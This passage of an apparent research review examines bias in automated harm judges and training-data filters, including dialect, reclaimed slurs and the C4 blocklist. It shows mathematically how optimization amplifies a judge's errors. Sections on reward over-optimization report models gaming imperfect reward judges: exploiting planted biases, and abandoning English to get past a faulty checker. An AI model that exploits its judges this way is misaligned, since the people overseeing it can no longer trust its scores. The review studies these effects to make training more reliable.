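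The improvement is smaller on more varied text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on about 7,800 texts that other language models had written and people had labelled as hateful or not. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful texts, and 18% of the texts it flagged were not hateful. The figures for Perspective were 87% and 23%. TweetHate, an open-source classifier, caught only 83% of the hateful texts, but only 14% of the texts it flagged were not hateful. GPT-5-mini scored only slightly higher than TweetHate on F1, which combines the two kinds of error.

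Most of GPT-5-mini's mistakes were over-flagging. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its accuracy also varied by group, with an F1 score of 0.96 for texts about Christians but between 0.75 and 0.77 for texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people.

Becker and colleagues found that Perspective still had trouble with the word "gay". It correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. In one of the texts the detectors wrongly flagged, someone said they were glad to be gay. The team suspected that their choice of threshold partly caused the problem, because it disappeared when they went back to the original HateBench results.

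Missed harm has been harder to fix. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that language models used as moderators had limited success detecting subtle hate speech and implicit racial or gender bias. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that prompted language models are more sensitive to context than trained classifiers, but that different models apply different criteria.

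Fasching and Lelkes found an example of this inconsistency when they tested sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. For slurs against racial groups, particularly Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. People could reasonably disagree about whether such a sentence is hateful, so neither model is plainly wrong. But a developer who swaps one judge for the other would change what counts as hate, perhaps without noticing.

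Recent evidence on African American English (AAE) is much scarcer. None of the audits above compared AAE sentences with mainstream equivalents, although other researchers have done so for reward models. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied models that detect emotions. On text with many AAE features, the best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, than on text with few. These models label emotion rather than harm, but a safety judge that mistakes ordinary AAE for anger could easily mistake it for hostility. An auditor would still have to check that the model was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

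### Reclaimed slurs

Newer judges are still unreliable on reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems (Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma and AI2's WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), with Perspective as a baseline. All of these are older models, so the results may not carry over to the best models of late 2026.

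The test used 300 social media posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and a homophobic slur. The posts came from a collection that Chance and Pattichis built for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) with annotators from the communities the slurs target. At least five annotators read each post and judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the targeted community. By majority vote, the slur was reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

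Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with this vote ranged from a kappa of −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. They did best on the b-word. On the n-word, every system scored below zero except Llama 3.1, which reached 0.04. A program that called every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only with extra instructions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, and it gave many derogatory uses of the b-word scores near zero.

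The comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because the annotators and the models had different tasks. The annotators assumed that the author was an insider, but the basic prompt didn't include that assumption. Several moderation systems could only label posts as harmful or not, so Chance and Chang had to treat "harmful" as "derogatory". WildGuard's developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Still, Llama Guard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur at high rates, even though its own policy defines hate as text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" and most reclaimed uses do neither.

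Models built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, while WildGuard came last.

### Does a written policy or the speaker's identity help?

A developer can change a prompted judge's policy by rewriting its instructions, without retraining it. Chance and Chang tried this with a second prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. The second prompt also told the models to assume that the author was an insider, as the annotators had done, so the improvements could have come from the definitions or from sharing the annotators' assumption.

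The models' explanations give some reason to doubt the definitions. With the new prompt, models repeated words from the definition, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", and used the prompt's vocabulary to justify both labels. Their earlier explanations more often pointed to details in the post, such as emoji or an affectionate tone. An explanation that repeats the definition is weak evidence of understanding, though it doesn't prove that the model ignored the text.

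ShieldGemma's results are easier to interpret because it returns a probability that a text breaks a written policy. Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. But the probability fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses, by an average of 0.13 and 0.06 respectively. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. Much like a higher threshold for flagging, the new line reduced over-flagging but made missed harm more likely.

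Giving models information about the speaker has had mixed results too. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit or implicit signs of a speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that this sometimes changed whether four language models classified the text as hate speech. Such a change can be correct when the text contains a reclaimed slur, but the models' sensitivity varied with the ethnicity and with how the text signalled it. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) gave a classifier of reclaimed slurs information about the user's likely identity, but its overall scores didn't improve. This fits the earlier finding by Dorn and colleagues that language models kept flagging harmless posts by insiders even after being told who had written them.

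Chance and Pattichis found varied attitudes among annotators from the same communities, and they question whether membership alone makes someone's label reliable. Even a judge that used the speaker's identity well would often lack that information, because a filter sorting billions of web pages rarely has a record of who wrote them.

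## How does optimization pass a judge's errors on to a model?

Filtering, selection and reward training all turn the judge's score for a text into a weight. The text's new probability is its old probability times this weight, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A judge that wrongly gives a dialect low scores therefore makes the dialect rarer. How much rarer depends on how the method turns scores into weights. The same bias can remove a quarter of the dialect's share under one method and most of it under another.

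### Filtering

In filtering, a text's weight is its chance of passing. In an invented corpus, every text is harmless and 1% of texts are in a dialect. The judge flags 30% of the dialect texts and 5% of the others. The dialect texts that pass make up 0.7% of the original corpus (1% × 0.70), and the other texts that pass make up 94.05% (99% × 0.95). Filtering therefore reduces the dialect's share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.74% (0.7 / 94.75).

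A model trained to predict the next token gets its lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its training data, so it would learn to produce the dialect about a quarter less often. The damage is limited because the filter is applied only once, multiplying the odds of dialect text by the ratio of the two pass rates (0.70 / 0.95). A second filter would multiply the odds again, unless it flagged the same texts.

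Individual constructions can lose a far larger share than the dialect as a whole. Suppose one construction appears in 10% of the dialect texts, and the judge flags 90% of the texts that contain it. The construction would fall from one text in 1,000 to about one in 9,500, while the dialect would lose only a quarter of its share. The remaining dialect text would also be less typical of how people use the dialect.

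The same arithmetic applies to a system that discards flagged outputs and generates new ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Outputs with curses get zero probability, and all other outputs keep their original relative probabilities.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-n selection, the model writes *n* drafts and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose half of all drafts are in dialect and the judge always scores mainstream English higher. The system then returns a dialect reply only if every draft is in dialect. With four drafts, the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

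A real judge's preference would probably be weaker. The last column of the table assumes that the judge scores the mainstream draft higher in 60% of comparisons with a draft in the other variety, and that scores in both varieties follow bell curves of the same width. All the numbers are invented.

| Drafts | Dialect replies if the judge always prefers mainstream English | Dialect replies if it does so 60% of the time |
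|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 35% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 29% |

The weaker preference matters more as the number of drafts grows, because the winning draft comes from the top of the range of scores, where a small difference between two averages makes a large relative difference.

Selecting drafts doesn't by itself change the model's weights. But developers sometimes train a model on the drafts the judge picks, so each round starts from the result of the last. With the judge that always prefers mainstream English, picking one of four drafts reduces the share written in dialect from 50% to 6%, and a second round reduces it to 0.0015%.

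### Training on the judge's score

Korbak and colleagues point out that if reinforcement learning maximizes only the judge's score, the optimal model writes only the top-scoring text, over and over, even if the judge is perfect. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from the original model.

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the texts that the new model writes. Here π(*y*) is the new model's probability of writing text *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the original model's. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical.

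Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) used this method in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2 model with a toxicity classifier as the reward and a KL penalty to keep its writing fluent. They argue that a classifier biased against identity mentions will steer a model away from writing about minority groups, and they designed their own classifier to reduce that bias.

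For a given prompt, let *r*(*y*) be the judge's score for reply *y*, and let β set the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add the term λ(Σ π(*y*) − 1), where λ is a constant to be found. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) is zero:

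*r*(*y*) − β(ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives ln π(*y*) = ln π₀(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight is now exp(*r*(*y*)/β). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the score comes from a model of human preferences or from a pass/fail check.

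### Why a small bias can become a large change

Suppose the original model answers some prompt in dialect 10% of the time, and the judge scores dialect replies 0.5 lower than equally good mainstream replies. If β is 0.5, the weight of each dialect reply is multiplied by exp(−1), or 0.37. Their share of replies falls to 0.1 × 0.37 / (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9), which is 3.9%. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is exp(−5), or 0.0067, and the share falls to about 0.075%. The table also includes a judge with a tenth of this bias.

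| Judge's bias against dialect replies | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 0.075% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.075% | effectively 0 |

The effect of a judge's bias depends only on the ratio of the bias to β, and it grows exponentially with that ratio. A developer who finds a bias of 0.05 therefore can't tell whether it is small without knowing β, which controls how strongly training optimizes the score.

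Optimization can skew a model's replies even when the judge is accurate. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider two replies, one of which 51% of people prefer. A reward model that captures this exactly scores the preferred reply slightly higher, and with no KL penalty the policy learns to give only that reply. With a penalty, the result depends on the penalty's weight, β. In the standard model of preferences, the two scores differ by ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the original model gave both replies equally often, the trained model would give the preferred one 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority's preference virtually disappears, preference collapse.

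The size of the average bias doesn't determine the outcome either. Suppose a pass/fail judge scores flagged replies 0 and all others 1, and flags 30% of harmless dialect replies but only 5% of harmless mainstream ones. Dialect replies then score 0.25 lower on average. At β = 0.1, the flagged replies almost disappear and the rest keep their proportions, as in filtering, so the dialect's share of replies falls from 10% to 7.6%. If the judge instead took 0.25 off every dialect reply, the share would fall to 0.9%. In theory, then, a small penalty on every dialect reply can reduce the dialect's share more than rejecting some of those replies outright.

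Real training may not reach the best policy in the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small, a model trained on pass/fail scores will tend to collapse onto a few accepted outputs, because this is easier for a language model to learn than dropping only the rejected ones. In that case, a pass/fail judge could do much more harm to a dialect than a filter with the same error rates.

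Training can also stop before it gets that far. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if training steadily pushes one output more strongly than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. Without a KL penalty, long training therefore has much the same effect as a small β.

### Harm that the judge misses

When a judge wrongly flags harmless text, optimization makes that text rarer in the model's outputs. When it misses some kinds of harm more often than others, those kinds become a larger share of the harm that remains. Suppose that 4% of a model's outputs are overtly harmful and 1% are covertly harmful. The judge catches 95% of the overt harm and 20% of the covert harm, and the developer discards everything it catches. Covert harm then grows from 20% of the harmful outputs to 80%.

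| | Share of outputs before | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 4% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Covert harm | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All harm | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Covert harm rises from 20% to 80% of total harm, although it hasn't become more common. The judge has been useful, since total harm has fallen by four-fifths. But most of the remaining harm is the kind this judge is bad at finding, and running the same judge again would find none of it.

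Reward training can also increase covert harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect automated judges, notes that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. But covert harm grows much only if the judge scores it higher than harmless replies. If both get the same score, both become only slightly more common as the flagged outputs disappear. Using the same invented figures, if the missed covert replies scored 0.2 higher than harmless ones, they would grow to about 6% of outputs at β = 0.1.

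### Reward over-optimization

Training against an imperfect judge often improves a model at first and then makes it worse. Researchers call the second phase reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

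The gold score rose and then fell with both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* selection. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). For *n* drafts, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 for four drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline.

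Random noise alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Texts that score one point higher would then be half a point better on average, so selecting for higher scores would improve quality more slowly but never lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to systematic failures on unfamiliar text. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of the answers it was trained on, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

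Gao and colleagues measure how far a reward model departs from its labels, and they assume that the labels are right. They acknowledge that they didn't measure the gap between labels and what people really want. If labellers misread African American English (AAE), a gold standard that reproduced their judgments would share the mistake, and its score could keep rising while AAE disappeared from the model's replies.

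They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate the safe distance to the amount of data. They trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

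In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the safe distance for a given prompt depends on the amount of data relevant to it. If only 1% of the comparisons helped a reward model judge replies in a dialect, the safe distance for those replies would be about 4.6 units shorter than if all the comparisons did. A single limit that suited most prompts could then be too loose for dialect prompts. The researchers didn't test this on dialects or any other subgroup.

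### Random errors and systematic ones

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias, and noise. In the KL formula, noise that is unrelated to dialect multiplies the average weight of dialect and mainstream replies by the same factor, so it doesn't change their shares. The bias changes the shares even if it is much smaller than the noise.

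Experiments mostly support this distinction. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic and added errors to the program that checked their answers. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the models' final performance. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result. A Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped.

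In their test that most resembles a dialect bias, Egashira and colleagues trained two models with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. One model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to answer in Chinese, and then learned the arithmetic. They call this a delay, because the model's accuracy eventually recovered. But if the rejected variety were a minority dialect, abandoning it would itself be the harm. The result is direct evidence that a trained model can drop a whole language because a judge rejects it. But the bias was far more extreme than any that researchers have found in a real judge, and the second model didn't switch languages.

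Another of their tests shows that a judge's error rate is a poor predictor of how much its errors harm the model. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low, and the models stopped improving at a mediocre level. A second checker accepted near misses on one side only. It made fewer errors at the start, but its models ended up worse, probably because all its errors pushed the models in the same direction.

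Some errors of today's reward models are systematic too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a major benchmark. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was phrased with uncertainty. The reward models' scores also correlated weakly with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues didn't train language models on these scores, so they didn't measure how much of the bias a language model would inherit.

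### When a model doesn't inherit the bias

Reward training passes on a judge's bias only if the bias affects some replies to a prompt more than others. Suppose a judge marks down every reply to questions containing the word "gay" by the same amount. In the KL formula, this penalty also appears in *Z* and cancels, so it doesn't change how the model learns to answer. If the judge rejects every reply, the model can't learn from the score which replies are better, and it may fail to improve on those questions. Filtering, by contrast, compares texts across the whole corpus, so it can remove most of what people have written about a subject.

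Weak optimization also limits the damage. With a large β, few drafts or a short training run, a modest bias may have no noticeable effect. Models also take time to start exploiting a bias. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave judges eight deliberate biases. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

Errors on outputs that a model almost never writes also have little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The training update for an output is proportional to its current probability, so a rare output gets only a small update. They show that two policies trained with different scores for such outputs stay close overall.

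A model can stay close to its original distribution and still lose a minority dialect. If it writes in dialect 0.1% of the time and then stops completely, its overall distribution changes by only 0.1%. The result also implies that a dialect, once rare, is hard to bring back with a corrected judge, which can reward only the few examples the model still writes.

Finally, other training signals can offset a bias, but only if they favor what the judge penalizes. Suppose a developer alternates a judge that scores dialect replies 0.5 lower with one that scores both varieties equally. The average bias halves to 0.25. At β = 0.1, the dialect's share would fall from 10% to 0.9% instead of 0.075%. To cancel the bias, the second judge would have to score dialect replies 0.5 higher than mainstream ones.

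Egashira and colleagues found a similar limit when they alternated their faulty checkers with a correct one. In the milder cases, using the correct checker once every ten steps restored most of the lost accuracy. In the case where training had collapsed, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit the faulty checker had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers, since the correct checker didn't penalize the habit.

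## What does filtering for harm remove from training data?

Harm filters remove a lot of pornography and abuse, but also medical pages, legal documents and other text that few people would call harmful. The best-documented filter, a word blocklist, removed pages in African American English (AAE) at nearly seven times the rate of pages in white-aligned English. That figure relies on automated estimates of each page's dialect. Many developers now use trained classifiers, but much less is known about whose text these remove.

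### Blocklists and classifiers

The simplest filter discards every document that contains a word from a list of banned words, called a blocklist. The best-known example is the filter used for C4, a widely used collection of web pages from April 2019. Its blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", was originally written to stop a search engine from suggesting rude completions.

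The alternative is a trained classifier with a threshold. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe one such recipe in unusual detail. The dataset contains three trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. The team filtered the web pages for harm as follows:

1. They trained two small classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on comments that Jigsaw had published with labels such as "toxic", "threat" and "insult".
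2. They split each web page into sentences and ran both classifiers on every sentence.
3. They deleted any sentence that scored above 0.4 and kept the rest of the page.

The team also tried a stricter threshold of 0.0004, which removed 29% to 35% of the text, compared with 5.5% to 7.3% at 0.4, and generally produced better models. They still chose 0.4 because the stricter filter would have left them short of text, not because they had judged how much harm was acceptable.

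A filter that deletes every document containing a blocklisted word removes long documents more often than short ones. Suppose one word in 20,000 is on the blocklist, and these words are scattered at random. A 400-word page then has a 2% chance of removal, a 5,000-word article 22%, and a 100,000-word book more than 99%. C4 shows the same pattern. The counts in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) imply that the blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

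Deleting only the flagged sentences keeps most of a long page, but it can remove the dialect and leave the text around it. If an interview quotes a speaker of African American English and the classifier wrongly flags the quotations as harmful, only the interviewer's questions will remain in the training data.

Classifiers in training recipes are often based on the harm classifiers covered earlier. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building training datasets, trained a toxicity classifier on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to match Perspective API. It evaluated the classifier by how well its scores correlated with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. By that measure, a classifier does better if it reproduces Perspective's mistakes than if it corrects them.

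Some filters classify text by where it was published, without checking its wording. OSCAR, another web dataset, identifies adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes as a list usually used to control internet access in schools. The list also includes sites with user-posted content, including several social networks. Soldaini and colleagues dropped everything from 26,123 Reddit forums that were banned or counted as adult. A forum counted as adult if more than 10% of its posts had an adult tag, so the filter could discard up to nine ordinary posts for every adult one.

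### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had been cleaned the same way but without the blocklist. They used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Pornography was clearly a minority of what the blocklist removed, though some of the other clusters contained hate speech.

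Dodge and colleagues then searched for mentions of 22 identities, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "female". For each, they calculated how much more often it appeared in removed pages than expected by chance. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the strongest association with removal, well ahead of words for race and ethnicity. They report this association rather than removal rates, so we can't say what share of pages mentioning "gay" the list removed.

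They also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". In that sample, 22% of the documents with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If the team read 50 documents for each word, the uncertainty ranges are wide, at roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

Most of the removed pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people were offensive or sexual, and many developers would want to exclude them. But if a quarter or a third of all those removed pages were harmless, the blocklist also removed a lot of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. A model trained on the remaining text would have less material from which to learn that "gay" is usually just a description.

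The blocklist even affected the vocabulary of T5, a language model trained on C4, because T5's developers derived its English tokens from the filtered data. The word "sex" is on the list, so T5 has no single token for it and splits it into "s" and "ex".

The blocklist also missed harmful text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Luccioni and Viviano, who found a significant amount of hate speech and explicit sexual content in C4 even after filtering. Luccioni and Viviano concluded that developers should filter more thoroughly, while Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web data. The two recommendations are compatible, because a better filter could remove more of the hate speech and fewer of the medical pages.

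### Pages in African American English

Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each page was in.

| Predicted variety | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

African American English (AAE) was already very rare in the data before the blocklist cut its share by more than a third. The published figures imply that it fell from about one page in 900 to one in 1,400. AAE may have been rare because people use it less on web pages than in conversation or on social media.

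Earlier cleaning steps may also have removed some dialect writing. A language detector first identified 1.1 billion documents as English. Other rules, such as dropping lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, reduced these to 395 million. Any of these steps could affect informal writing more than edited prose, but Dodge and colleagues measured dialect only for the blocklist.

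Dodge and colleagues estimated dialect much as Sap and colleagues did, with a program that links words to the racial makeup of the places where people tweet them. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built the program in 2016 from 60 million tweets and census data. It estimates the probability of each dialect for a page, and Dodge and colleagues used the most probable one.

This method is less reliable on web pages than on tweets. Web pages are longer and cover different subjects, and Dodge and colleagues don't report checking the program's labels on them. Because AAE pages are so rare, even a tiny error rate could make most of the AAE labels wrong. If the program mislabelled one white-aligned page in 1,000 as AAE, those errors would make up nearly 390,000 of the about 440,000 pages labelled AAE before the blocklist was applied.

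The labels and the blocklist also depend on some of the same words. The blocklist includes the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which Davidson and colleagues found is much more common in black-aligned tweets than in white-aligned ones. A page containing that word is therefore more likely to be labelled AAE, and the blocklist always removes it. An AAE page without such words might be labelled mainstream English and kept. This would make the removal rate for AAE look higher than it is, but harmless mainstream pages mislabelled as AAE would make it look lower.

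The blocklist almost certainly removed pages with vocabulary typical of AAE tweets far more often than other pages. The true removal rate for pages that AAE speakers would recognize as their own variety could be well above or below 42%. Dodge and colleagues had no information about who wrote the pages, so their claim that documents "associated with Black and Hispanic authors" were more likely to be excluded goes beyond their evidence.

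### Whose pages do other filters drop?

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied website authors more directly, through what they say about themselves. It collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and paired each with one other page from the same site. Programs extracted the site's topic, its country and, for individuals, roles such as "teacher" or "mother". The country labels were about 91% accurate. The team chose not to extract race or gender, which people state less often on such pages and a program could easily get wrong.

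They then ran ten filters on the paired pages. Six select for "quality", mostly by similarity to sources such as Wikipedia, and four select for pages in English. None of them detects harm, but developers typically use filters like these alongside a harm filter, so they also affect whose writing a model learns from.

One widely used set of rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as a page's length, repetition and frequency of common words. It removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers but only 16% of pages by counsellors. A quality classifier modelled on GPT-3's, set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower quality scores, though the relationship was weak.

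Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. They had expected the filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors. Organizations lost a larger share partly because they run most of the shopping sites, whose pages are often short lists of products.

Filters for English text gave low scores to pages from Asia. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others were entirely in English but full of local names that the filter misclassified as another language. Asia still had the lowest scores on all four English filters after adjustment for topic and page length.

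That adjustment is the main advantage of this study over the audits of harm filters. Topic had more influence on the quality scores than the author's region or whether the author was an individual. A raw gap between two groups can therefore come largely from what they write about. Dodge and colleagues didn't make a similar adjustment when comparing dialects, so subject matter could explain some of the gap between 42% and 6.2%.

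*AboutMe* tested each filter separately, but developers combine them. Soldaini and colleagues found that their quality, harm and duplicate filters removed mostly different text. Small losses for a group at each step could therefore add up to a large one.

### What do recent training recipes do?

Filtering for harm is still common. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. It also lists cultural bias among the known problems of filtering.

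Older filters remain in use because researchers reuse the datasets they produced. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) compares new quality filters on Dolma, so every model in the comparison learned from text that a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments had already screened. Stranisci and colleagues audited the C4 blocklist and Dolma's classifier in 2026, partly because developers have widely adopted both. Only the blocklist flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, so replacing a blocklist with a classifier can change which groups lose text, as well as how much they lose.

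Some newer work makes finer cuts, such as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens.

Commercial developers have usually published little about their filters. When Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the documentation in 2024, they found that OpenAI had used word lists and classifiers to remove erotic and other prohibited content from GPT-4's training data. Google had used Perspective to identify toxic text for PaLM 2, but hadn't published its threshold or said whether it removed the text. Meta appeared not to have filtered Llama 2's data for toxicity, and preferred to deal with toxic output later in training. Anthropic had published almost nothing about Claude's data.

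We don't know whether any open recipe from 2025 or 2026 reports removal rates by dialect or identity. Outside researchers calculated the rates for C4, which was possible only because they could recreate the data without the blocklist. If a developer releases only the filtered data, nobody else can do the same calculation.

### What a model gains and loses

Longpre and colleagues provide the best evidence of what filtering does to a model overall. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and another dataset, the Pile. They made some versions by removing every document that Perspective scored above a given threshold, and another by applying the C4 blocklist.

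The table shows the results for C4 as changes relative to a model trained on the version with no harm filter. "Recognizing toxicity" is the average result on four tests, after further training on each task. "Answering questions" covers up to 30 datasets, most of them unrelated to toxicity.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
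| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4 blocklist | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | not reported |
| Remove scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third, while question answering got only 2% worse. That is a strong argument for filtering, and many developers would accept the trade. The classifier also looks better than the blocklist, since it reduced toxic output more while removing a similar amount of text.

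However, Perspective both filtered the data and scored the output. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless AAE, a model that stops writing AAE will appear less toxic. The blocklist result is somewhat reassuring, because toxic output also fell when Perspective hadn't done the filtering. But Perspective still scored that model's output, and many of the blocklisted words also raise Perspective's toxicity scores.

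Perspective may also score long documents poorly. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input. Unless a developer splits a document into pieces, a filter based on Perspective would miss abuse after that point and could discard a long article because of its opening paragraph.

The loss in recognizing toxicity was largest on the hardest tests. With the threshold at 0.3, scores barely changed on two of the four tests, but on the hardest one, made of texts designed to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The model that did best on all four tests was trained on data from which Longpre and colleagues had removed the *least* toxic documents. A guard model built from a heavily filtered language model may therefore be worse at detecting harmful text, because it has seen less of it.

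The losses in question answering are less certain. Longpre and colleagues point out that filtering leaves less training data, which alone could explain the decline. But removing the least toxic 8% of C4 improved question answering, so the amount of data can't be the only factor. The toxicity filter may also lower scores by removing useful writing. In both datasets, high-toxicity documents scored higher on "quality" than low-toxicity ones, and books were the most toxic part of the Pile and among the most valuable for training. The team trained each version only once, so differences of about a percentage point could be due to chance.

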